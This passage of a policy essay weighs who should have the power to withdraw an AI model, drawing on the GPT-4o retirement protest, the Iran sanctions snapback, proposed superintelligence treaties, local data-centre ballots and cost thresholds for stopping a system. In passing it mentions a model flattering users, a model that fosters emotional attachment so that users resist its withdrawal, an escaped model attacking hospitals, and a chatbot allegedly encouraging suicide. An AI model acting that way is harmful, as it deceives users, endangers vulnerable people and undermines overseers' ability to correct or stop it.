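The users were right to object to how OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, with no notice and no safety reason. Some had built their work around the model, and losing it overnight could itself have harmed people who relied on it when they were distressed. The protest also seems to have changed how the company treats its users. In September 2025, OpenAI postponed the retirement of an older voice feature after similar complaints, and it gave advance notice of later model retirements. Wu found that 46% of the posts that made a specific demand asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% that asked for continued access. This suggests that many protesters wanted a fair process as well as their old model, though the classification is rough because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI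 model, and had checked only part of its work.

On the other reading, the protest kept a harmful model in use for six more months. Austin Gordon was found dead on November 2, 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that in a conversation three days earlier, ChatGPT encouraged him to end his life, according to CBS News. In her lawsuit, she seeks safeguards on GPT-4o specifically, Courthouse News reports. If Gordon was using GPT-4o, he had access to it only because OpenAI had brought it back. These are allegations, and a different model might not have protected him, but they show how delaying a model's withdrawal could contribute to a death.

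Treating users' loyalty as evidence that a model should stay is also a problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. OpenAI had learned that users' approval can mislead in April 2025, when it relied on the approval of test users and released a model that flattered them. It wrote then that interpreting user feedback correctly was its own responsibility. Three months later, it reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o within a day, at the request of the users most attached to the model.

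OpenAI still had reason to listen to attached users, who know things the company may not, such as how much their work depends on a model and what a sudden removal would do to them. But they are poorly placed to judge whether the model is bad for them, and they cannot see how it affects everyone else. Their protest was good evidence that OpenAI needed to withdraw the model more slowly and explain the withdrawal better, but much weaker evidence that it should keep the model indefinitely.

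OpenAI could have acted on both points in August by restoring GPT-4o for a fixed period, perhaps two or three months, and explaining any safety concerns it had. Users would have had time to move their work and prepare for the loss, and the model would have been gone by mid-November at the latest. Lai suggests other ways to soften an ending, such as archives or tools for carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model. In about 3.5% of the posts with a specific demand, protesters went further and asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which in some cases meant publishing GPT-4o's weights. If OpenAI had published them, no one could have withdrawn the model again.

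## International authority: the Iran sanctions snapback and proposals for an AI halt

No international body can order a company to withdraw an AI system worldwide. In early December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) still treated global guardrails as a goal that would require American and Chinese support. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market, but the developer could comply and keep offering the model elsewhere.

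The United Nations Security Council comes closest to having formal international authority to reverse AI deployment. The UN Charter lets it declare a threat to international peace and order every member state to take measures against it, and nothing in the Charter excludes AI. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so their governments could veto action against models they wanted to keep. In 2015, diplomats agreed on a way to restore UN sanctions on Iran that no permanent member could veto.

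### How the snapback got around the veto

In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU. In return, Resolution 2231 provided for lifting the UN's earlier sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore wrote a way of restoring the sanctions into the resolution, known as the snapback. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that they deliberately designed it to prevent a veto.

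A country in the deal could start the process by notifying the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, the old sanctions returned after the 30 days. The draft resolution reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library recalls the ten-day limit.

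A veto normally stops the Council from acting, but here it would stop the sanctions relief from continuing. Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back even if every other member disagreed, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to preserve the relief.

The snapback was only partly a pre-committed trigger. The negotiators had fixed the response and the timetable years in advance, but a single government could start the process if it believed there had been a breach. Inspectors did not have to confirm the breach, and a government that saw one could choose not to report it.

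### The disputed American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020 his administration tried to use the snapback anyway. It argued in a United Nations (2020) document that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a country with a "fixed right" to start the process. On this view, leaving the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not remove a right that came from the Council.

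Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president declined to take the matter further. After the 30 days, the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force. Almost no other government treated them as restored, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

The American reading of the text was at least arguable, but it failed because even an automatic procedure depends on other governments accepting that it has started. An AI agreement would have the same weakness unless it specified who could report a breach and whether a country kept that right after leaving the agreement or breaking it.

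### How the expiry date forced a decision

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute in January 2020 but did not take it to the Council for more than five years. During that time Iran accumulated over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, although the deal allowed enrichment only to 3.67%. The Europeans had some reason to wait, because they hoped to revive the deal and could threaten sanctions only until they imposed them.

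But Resolution 2231, and the snapback with it, was due to expire on October 18, 2025. The process took 30 days, so the Europeans had to start by mid-September. Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency in October, which made it risky to leave the vote until the end. That summer the Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, cooperated with inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy them, and they notified the Council on August 28, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

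South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, proposed the required resolution. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted on September 19 to continue the relief, while nine members voted against and two abstained. The outcome depended on which question was put to the vote. If the Council had voted instead on whether to reimpose sanctions, those nine votes would have been just enough to pass the resolution, but Russia or China would presumably have vetoed it.

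The 30 days also gave the two sides time to negotiate. The French ambassador told the Council that European foreign ministers had met their Iranian counterpart twice since the process began, according to Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*. Russia and China proposed delaying the sanctions until April 18, 2026, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The Council rejected the proposal on September 26, again by nine votes to four. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time.

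Iran had called the first vote "a violation of international law", according to The New Region's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose Iran sanctions* (2025). A letter circulated at the United Nations (2025) argued that a country had to refer its complaint to the deal's own dispute process before going to the Council. Iran, Russia and China said the Europeans had not completed that process and had lost their rights by failing to keep their own side of the deal. The Europeans pointed to the dispute they had opened in 2020. On October 18, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the snapback had no legal effect.

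The snapback mechanism kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, as its designers intended. But it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void, and it did not settle the conflict. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

The expiry date probably explains why the Europeans acted when they did. Until 2025 they could wait another month without weakening their position much, but that year the power would lapse if they didn't use it. The same pressure might make a holder act too early, and Russia and China argued that diplomacy needed more time. But Iran's largest breaches were years old by then, so the deadline seems to have done more to end a delay than to rush the decision.

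### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Several people have proposed treaties that would let governments stop AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. Andrea Miotti later supported the British shutdown amendment.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they expect could take decades.

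An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and they could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to have a say over changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Unless the agreement provided a way to break a tie, however, either of the two members could presumably block a decision, as any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can with a veto.

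The main trigger is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

- below 10^22 operations, a developer would need no permission;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, the coalition would have to approve and monitor the training;
- above 10^24, the training would be illegal.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed maximum. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

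A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10^24 operations today would need 10^24 in two years, and a developer could then train it legally. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The research ban is its most controversial part, because governments would have to monitor what thousands of scientists were working on. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring, but they argue that a private race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

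Verification would rely mostly on tracking chips, which are easier to find than software. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factories. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help expose secret research.

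Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, governments could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which seems to allow sabotage or force. They might have little time to act, because the agreement lets countries keep their chips, and a country that broke it could quickly start a large training run. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose much of the AI they already use.

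The plan would not do much to reverse a deployment. It is designed to preserve access to existing AI. It focuses on training because controls on the use of finished models would have to be more invasive. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would need such controls if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe. The agreement might therefore have prevented Fable 5 if governments had signed it in time, but it would have given them no ready procedure for withdrawing the model in June 2026.

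They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter parts later.

### A treaty that allows development under conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier drafts and recommends a milder, conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

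In this plan, crossing the compute threshold brings scrutiny, and a pause depends on what the experts find. Expert review is a better way to identify a dangerous model than counting operations, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can have very different abilities and safeguards. It also leaves more room for argument. In June, Anthropic and US officials looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it mattered.

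The voting rule would largely determine who held this power. If the institutes had to agree unanimously, a developer's own government could block the pause. If a majority were enough, foreign officials could vote to stop an American company, and the United States would be unlikely to sign the agreement. A government would also have to enforce the pause, since the institutes mostly test and advise.

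Audits could also cover models already in use, and it would be sensible to give the network power over those too. A pause on development alone would stop a developer from building its next model but leave a faulty one on sale.

Reviewing the threshold regularly would help with falling computing requirements. According to the conditional treaty's review of earlier drafts, Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year for this purpose. An annual meeting could adjust a training limit but would be too slow to deal with an incident.

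### What governments agreed and proposed in 2026

The United States and China took a first step at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the title does not imply that the talks cover only superhuman systems. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both parts of the agreement but called the technology AI.

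Neither government said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. A direct line could still be useful. If an escaped Chinese model attacked American hospitals, Beijing could explain that it had not ordered the attack, and Washington could ask Beijing to have the model switched off, though Beijing would be free to refuse.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

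According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account in Xiong's article does not include this. Even if both governments keep to the principle, it restricts how armies use AI but gives neither country power over the other's systems.

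Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
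- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail depends on someone being able to stop a system, but the proposal does not specify who that would be or what would oblige them to act. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and these may be more specific. The institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Those limitations are a good reason to want a reliable way to intervene after release.

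None of these initiatives includes a power to stop an AI system. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The government rejected a domestic kill switch partly because it could not reach American systems, but the compact it is now seeking could not reach them either, at least as Burnham has described it. Independent checks and faster reporting would still be useful, because anyone who later held the power to stop an AI system would need the information.

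### Could a snapback work for AI?

An AI snapback would need existing restrictions to restore. The Security Council had imposed its sanctions on Iran before 2015, so governments only had to decide whether to restore them. No comparable international restrictions on AI exist, so countries would first have to agree on measures, such as cutting off exports of AI chips, and then suspend them for every country that followed the safety rules. Trump's position in Shenzhen suggests the United States would not agree to this now.

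Under an AI agreement that copied the rules of Resolution 2231, the countries with the power to force a halt would also be the most likely targets of one. Iran, by contrast, had no vote on the Security Council and could not start a snapback against Britain. If the United States and China both joined, China could report an American model as dangerous and then veto the resolution that would let the model keep running. The United States could do the same to a Chinese model. Each would have a strong commercial reason to make a false report, and fear of this would probably keep both from signing.

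Requiring several countries to report the breach together, or independent testers to confirm it, would make abuse harder. Confirmation would be worth the delay if the complaint concerned a country's long-term conduct, but it might be too slow in an emergency.

Thirty days is too slow for some incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, 2026. A 30-day government process started that day would have ended on August 15, more than two weeks after OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model it had missed. An attack on banks or power grids could do most of its damage within hours.

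The power to order an immediate stop should stay with the company and its home government, which can also carry out the order. A faster snapback could stop a model as soon as a country reported it, and restart it unless the other parties confirmed the order within a few days. But a country could use this to take a rival's best model offline briefly whenever it liked. Other countries could use the thirty-day snapback if the home government refused to act. The thirty days would give countries time to negotiate, as they did with Iran, and each country could still block the model at home in the meantime.

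Breaches of an AI halt would be harder to prove than Iran's. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and enrichment needs large industrial plants. A copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives, and a government could run the model in an ordinary data centre. Testers may also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, even with full access to it. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

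A snapback would therefore suit slow-developing breaches that inspectors can see, such as a country expelling inspectors, building an undeclared data centre or exceeding a training limit. Other countries should be able to impose the penalty without the offender's help. Stopping chip exports is a good option because few companies make advanced chips, though a country with a large stockpile could withstand this for some time. No penalty would recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

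If governments did create such a mechanism, it should expire after a short term, perhaps two years, and renewing it should require a new agreement. The Europeans waited more than five years before using theirs, and a frontier model is usually obsolete long before that. A short term would also make it easier for Washington and Beijing to try the arrangement, since neither would be giving the other permanent power over its AI industry. The danger is that a country planning a breach could wait for the agreement to lapse.

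## Popular votes: the data-centre ballots of November 2026

In many parts of the United States, voters can overrule their local officials without waiting for Congress or a treaty. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings whose servers train and run AI models, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The industry won only one measure by either count.

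### What voters restricted, and why

Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Five were full bans and twelve were partial bans, some covering only large sites. Maine voters also approved three six-month moratoriums. Most of the rest changed zoning, required financial guarantees or gave residents a vote on future projects.

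Voters rejected all 13 measures that would have favoured data centres. Seven of these were advisory, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% voted no, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). Two of the 27 successful measures were also advisory, so nine of the 41 results were not binding.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved a large project. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the rule would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre already planned there. The mayor, who opposed the rule, objected to treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centres. Residents who supported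 the rule blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The result is therefore weak evidence that people in Harwood like data centres.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters elsewhere worried about water, electricity, noise and land use. Many also felt that officials had shut them out. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants more openness about these projects, said people were tired of hearing about them "way after the fact". These complaints are about the buildings and how officials approved them, and are little evidence of whether voters want anyone to withdraw the models that run inside.

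### How the Janesville ordinance works

In Janesville, Wisconsin, the dispute was over a city-owned site where General Motors ran an assembly plant until 2008. A developer, Viridian Partners, had proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings that would draw 800 megawatts. Opponents needed 3,915 signatures to put their own ordinance on the ballot. In January 2026 the clerk's office certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia News' *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026).

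Under the ordinance, as summarised in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the city needs voters' approval to lease, sell or transfer the undeveloped land, or to allow development on it, if the project costs more than $450 million. A simple majority at a general or special election decides. If voters say no, any new plan above that cost needs another referendum.

The ordinance would apply to projects based on their price, so it would cover a car factory as readily as a data centre, but not a smaller data centre. Viridian's project would have cost about $10 million per megawatt, and at that rate a developer could build up to 45 megawatts with only the council's approval.

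*Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) reports that the ordinance won 62.82% of the vote in unofficial results. Under Wisconsin law, the mayor cannot veto the ordinance, and for two years the council cannot repeal or amend it without going back to the voters.

A court could still block Janesville's ordinance. Wisconsin Radio Network's *Residents petition for former GM site sent to November ballot* reports that city officials had warned the measure might violate state law. Wisconsin courts do not let voters use petitions to set zoning or to undo a council's existing legislative decisions. But in 2003 the state's supreme court accepted a proposed ordinance that would require a village to hold a referendum before starting any building project of its own that cost $1 million or more. Janesville's ordinance looks similar because the city owns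 the land, but a private company would do the building. A developer with billions of dollars at stake might well argue in court that this difference matters.

The vote came more than nine months after the clerk's office certified the signatures. Some residents had urged the council to adopt the limits immediately, because waiting gave the city time to push the project through. The project collapsed before election day, so voters gained a veto over future projects instead.

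### What a local vote can reach

Most of these measures apply only to future building. In April, two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, another Wisconsin city, gave themselves a veto over large development districts, where a city pays for development with expected tax revenue. FOX6 News' *Port Washington data centers; referendum targets future developments* notes that this would not affect the $15 billion data centre campus already under way there.

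A referendum that overturns a decision by officials comes closer to a reversal. MultiState, which tracks state and local policy, calls this kind of vote "essentially a veto by the people". Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, used one in November to reject the rezoning of four pieces of land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. But officials can sometimes avoid such a vote. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data-centre ordinance they thought too weak. The council repealed it before they could vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could re-enact it at its next meeting. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that tax incentives for a data centre were not open to a referendum.

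None of these votes withdrew a model. People in Janesville can still use ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not need a server in their city to answer them. A developer can also build elsewhere. Milwaukee's main business association warned that requiring a referendum could "cause investment to move elsewhere". Many opponents would presumably welcome that, but moving a data centre to the next county would do very little to slow AI down. If enough places refused, adding computing power would become slower and more expensive, but this would affect future models more than those already in use.

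In June 1989, Sacramento residents voted to close Rancho Seco, a working nuclear power plant owned by their public utility, and the utility shut it down the next day. Private companies own frontier models, so voters would first need a law that let them order those companies to shut them down.

### How San Francisco restricted police technology and then relaxed the rules

A city can decide more easily which AI its own departments use. In May 2019 San Francisco's elected legislature, the Board of Supervisors, banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, the first such ban in a large American city. The same ordinance required departments to get the board's approval before using other new surveillance technology. The ban did not bind police forces elsewhere, and in 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face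 searches for them.

In March 2024 about 54% of the city's voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It let the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before sending the board of supervisors a policy for approval, and keep using it afterwards unless the board refused. The proposition did not expressly repeal the ban on facial recognition, but for other tools it removed the requirement that the police wait for the board's approval before using them.

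The voters in this case were less cautious than their elected politicians. Anyone who wants to give the public power over AI because people are worried about it should expect them to use that power to permit AI as well as to restrict it.

### Why a poll cannot stop a model

Polls measure opinion about AI more directly than votes on data-centre sites do. Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll from September 2026 in which half of US adults said that AI development should be paused. Six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity". Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

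Such figures depend heavily on the answers a pollster offers. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI on conditions with people who would never accept it. The word "paused" is also ambiguous, since a pause could last six months or thirty years, and could cover every model or only the largest.

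A poll also gives nobody the authority to act. No law makes the answers binding, and a sample of the public cannot decide for everyone else. Respondents know their answers won't take effect, so they have little reason to think about losing a tool they use at work. Officials can cite a poll to justify using their existing powers, and legislators can cite one to justify creating new ones.

### A ban that needs public support to end

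The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, would give public opinion a formal role. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would make its ban permanent.

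Under the statement, the ban continues unless both scientists and the public support lifting it. Requiring both is sensible because neither enthusiastic users nor experts whose careers depended on the technology could lift the ban on their own.

But the statement does not specify how to measure public support. Governments might use polls or a referendum, and they would have to decide whether people in countries without a frontier developer had a say. A short text written to attract signatures could hardly settle these questions, but a law would have to, because whoever chose the method and wording could strongly influence the result. The statement also concerns a technology that nobody had yet built, so it would give the public no say over the models people already use.

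### Should voters hold the authority?

The best argument for popular authority is that people who would suffer from a dangerous system should have a say in whether it keeps running. Most voters do not sell AI models or negotiate contracts with the companies that make them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Defense Secretary Hegseth did not have to persuade anyone outside the administration before acting against Anthropic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in response to its most attached customers, whereas a referendum would also have given a vote to people who never used the model but might have been harmed by its effects on others.

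This independence is limited because a company can spend heavily on a campaign, and a government that calls a referendum usually chooses the date and the question.

Speed is a more serious problem. Officials got Fable 5 taken offline in about a day, while Janesville took most of a year to hold its vote. Voters in June 2026 would also have had so little evidence that they would mostly have been choosing which side to trust.

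The limited reach of local ballots matters less in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based and voters can pass state laws directly. But the legislature cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless that law allows it or voters approve the change. A badly drafted definition of a dangerous model could therefore stay in force for years while the models change every few months.

Voters are therefore a poor choice to order an emergency stop. They are much better placed to decide lasting questions that depend on values as well as evidence, such as whether the police should use facial recognition or how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. They could also judge an emergency order after officials have made it.

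### Letting the public confirm or end an order

Switzerland has a procedure of this kind. Its parliament can bring an urgent law into force at once. If 50,000 citizens then demand a referendum, the law lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament passed a Covid-19 law this way in September 2020. Voters approved it the following June, with about 60% in favour, and supported later versions in two more referendums.

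The same rule would let a government suspend an AI system immediately but not keep it suspended for years without public consent. It would not have affected the brief suspension of Fable 5. It would suit a long ban on a whole class of models, where there is time for a campaign and the public can see what people lose under the ban. The US Constitution does not provide for national referendums, so Americans could use the rule only at state or local level.

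A citizens' assembly could decide sooner and with better information. Its members are residents, chosen at random to reflect the population, who hear evidence and discuss it before making a recommendation. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on the country's abortion law, ending in April 2017, and recommended changing it, though it could only advise. Parliament then called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

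A similar panel for an AI order could question officials, the company and independent testers over two or three weekends. Its members might see some of the secret evidence, as jurors in American espionage trials do without security clearances. The government would have to draw the names in advance to save time, and the panel would be harder to rig if this happened before anyone knew which company was involved. Someone would still choose the experts who brief the panel, so both the company and the officials should be able to call their own.

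The panel's decision would need legal force, or officials could ignore it. But a hundred people chosen by lot have a weaker claim to speak for the public than an electorate does. A sensible law might let them end an emergency order or extend it for a few months, and leave any permanent ban to the legislature or a referendum.

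## Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgment compared

Voters or a citizens' panel can review an emergency order, but someone else has to issue it first, usually without knowing whether the danger is real. Whoever has the authority to issue it can follow a trigger written in advance or judge the evidence at the time. Either way, it helps to know how sure they should be before stopping a system.

### How sure a holder should be

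Let C be the cost of a false stop, L the cost of a missed stop, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. If the holder stops the system, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because the stop is unnecessary with probability 1 − p. If the holder lets it run, the expected cost is p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

p > C / (C + L)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) applies this reasoning to software that classifies cases when some mistakes are worse than others. Doctors reason similarly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill. The same doctor, however, wants to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy.

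If a missed stop is 50 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. A holder who follows the rule will order many false stops, most of which will look foolish afterwards.

Suppose the holder is a company that counts its own losses from a stop at ten times their real size. It treats C as 10, so it waits until p reaches 10/60, or about 17%. When p is between 2% and 17%, it keeps running a system it ought to stop. At 10%, for example, running the system has an expected loss of 5, and stopping it has an expected loss of 0.9. A company that counted its own losses correctly but only a tenth of the harm to other people would also wait for 17%.

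Officials may be biased in the opposite direction. A minister whom the public would blame for an attack, but who loses nothing in an outage, might count only a tenth of C. That minister's threshold would fall to about 0.2%, and almost any serious jailbreak would be enough for a shutdown.

Binding the holder to a trigger in advance could correct both biases. People can agree on a threshold more fairly before they know whose product will cross it, and a company that has publicly promised to stop is harder to dissuade from stopping when sales are at stake.

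But nobody can observe p directly. A written trigger has to use something people can measure, such as a test score or a number of deaths, and it works only as well as that measure tracks the danger. L, the loss from a missed stop, is uncertain too. If L is 500 instead of 50, the threshold is 0.2%, so two experts who agree about the probability of a disaster can still disagree about whether to stop.

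### Why an honest holder may need a rule

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave a different argument for binding the holder to rules, which applies even if the holder is unbiased. Milton Friedman had already argued for fixed rules in monetary policy because officials have imperfect information and tools, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains. Kydland and Prescott assumed that officials understood the economy and wanted what society wanted, and found that discretion could still produce worse results than fixed rules because people anticipate what officials will do and change their behaviour.

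One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If the government would never build dams there, nobody would want to live on it. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision makes sense at the time, yet everyone would have been better off if the government could have ruled out the dams in advance.

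Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 0.5, the natural rate is 5% and people expect no inflation. A central bank that creates 2% inflation cuts unemployment to 4%, which may look worthwhile. But once people learn to expect the inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the inflation remains. A bank that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

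AI customers could behave like the people on the flood plain. A hospital that expects officials never to dare suspend its model has little reason to pay for a backup. If enough hospitals go without one, the harm from a false stop really does rise from 1 to 10, and an honest official would be right to wait for 17%. If customers were sure that a known trigger would lead to a stop, more of them would keep a second supplier, and stopping would do less harm. Kydland and Prescott's argument therefore matters most for models in use long enough for people to rely on them.

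Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker breaks them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules take effect only after two years. Two years is too long for AI, but requiring several months' notice before a company loosens its threshold would apply the same idea.

### What a fixed trigger can get wrong

The case for discretion rests mostly on the weaknesses of written triggers. A trigger may measure the wrong thing, such as training compute, which is easy to count but a poor indicator of a model's safeguards. It may also come too late, since a threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage would be met only after the harm had happened.

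Companies can also game a trigger. A developer might train a model to score just below a threshold, or stop running the test that would reveal a problem. And people can write triggers only for dangers they have thought of. For example, no company's safety framework in April 2025 would have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

Someone with the authority to decide case by case can also look at the wrong evidence or act too late, so none of this proves that judgment does better. Bank regulators and stock exchanges have used fixed triggers for decades, so their records allow a fairer comparison.

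### Bank supervision after the 2008 crisis

American bank regulators once relied almost entirely on discretion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying its debts. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that regulators preferred to work informally with banks, and that in about half the cases they had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem.

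Congress responded that year with a system called prompt corrective action. Regulators must place each bank in one of five categories according to its capital and take harsher measures as that capital falls. A bank in any of the three lowest categories has to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital. Once a bank's tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, is 2% of its assets or less, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days. The purpose stated in *12 U.S.C. § 1831o* is to resolve banks' problems at "the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund.

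The crisis that began in 2007 was the system's first serious test. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks went through the process between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, only slightly below the 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without going through the process. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process cut losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

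The main problem was that a bank's capital falls late, after its loans have gone bad. In early 2008, bad loans already made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with about 1.3% at healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, so a trigger based on bad loans could have given regulators a year or more of warning.

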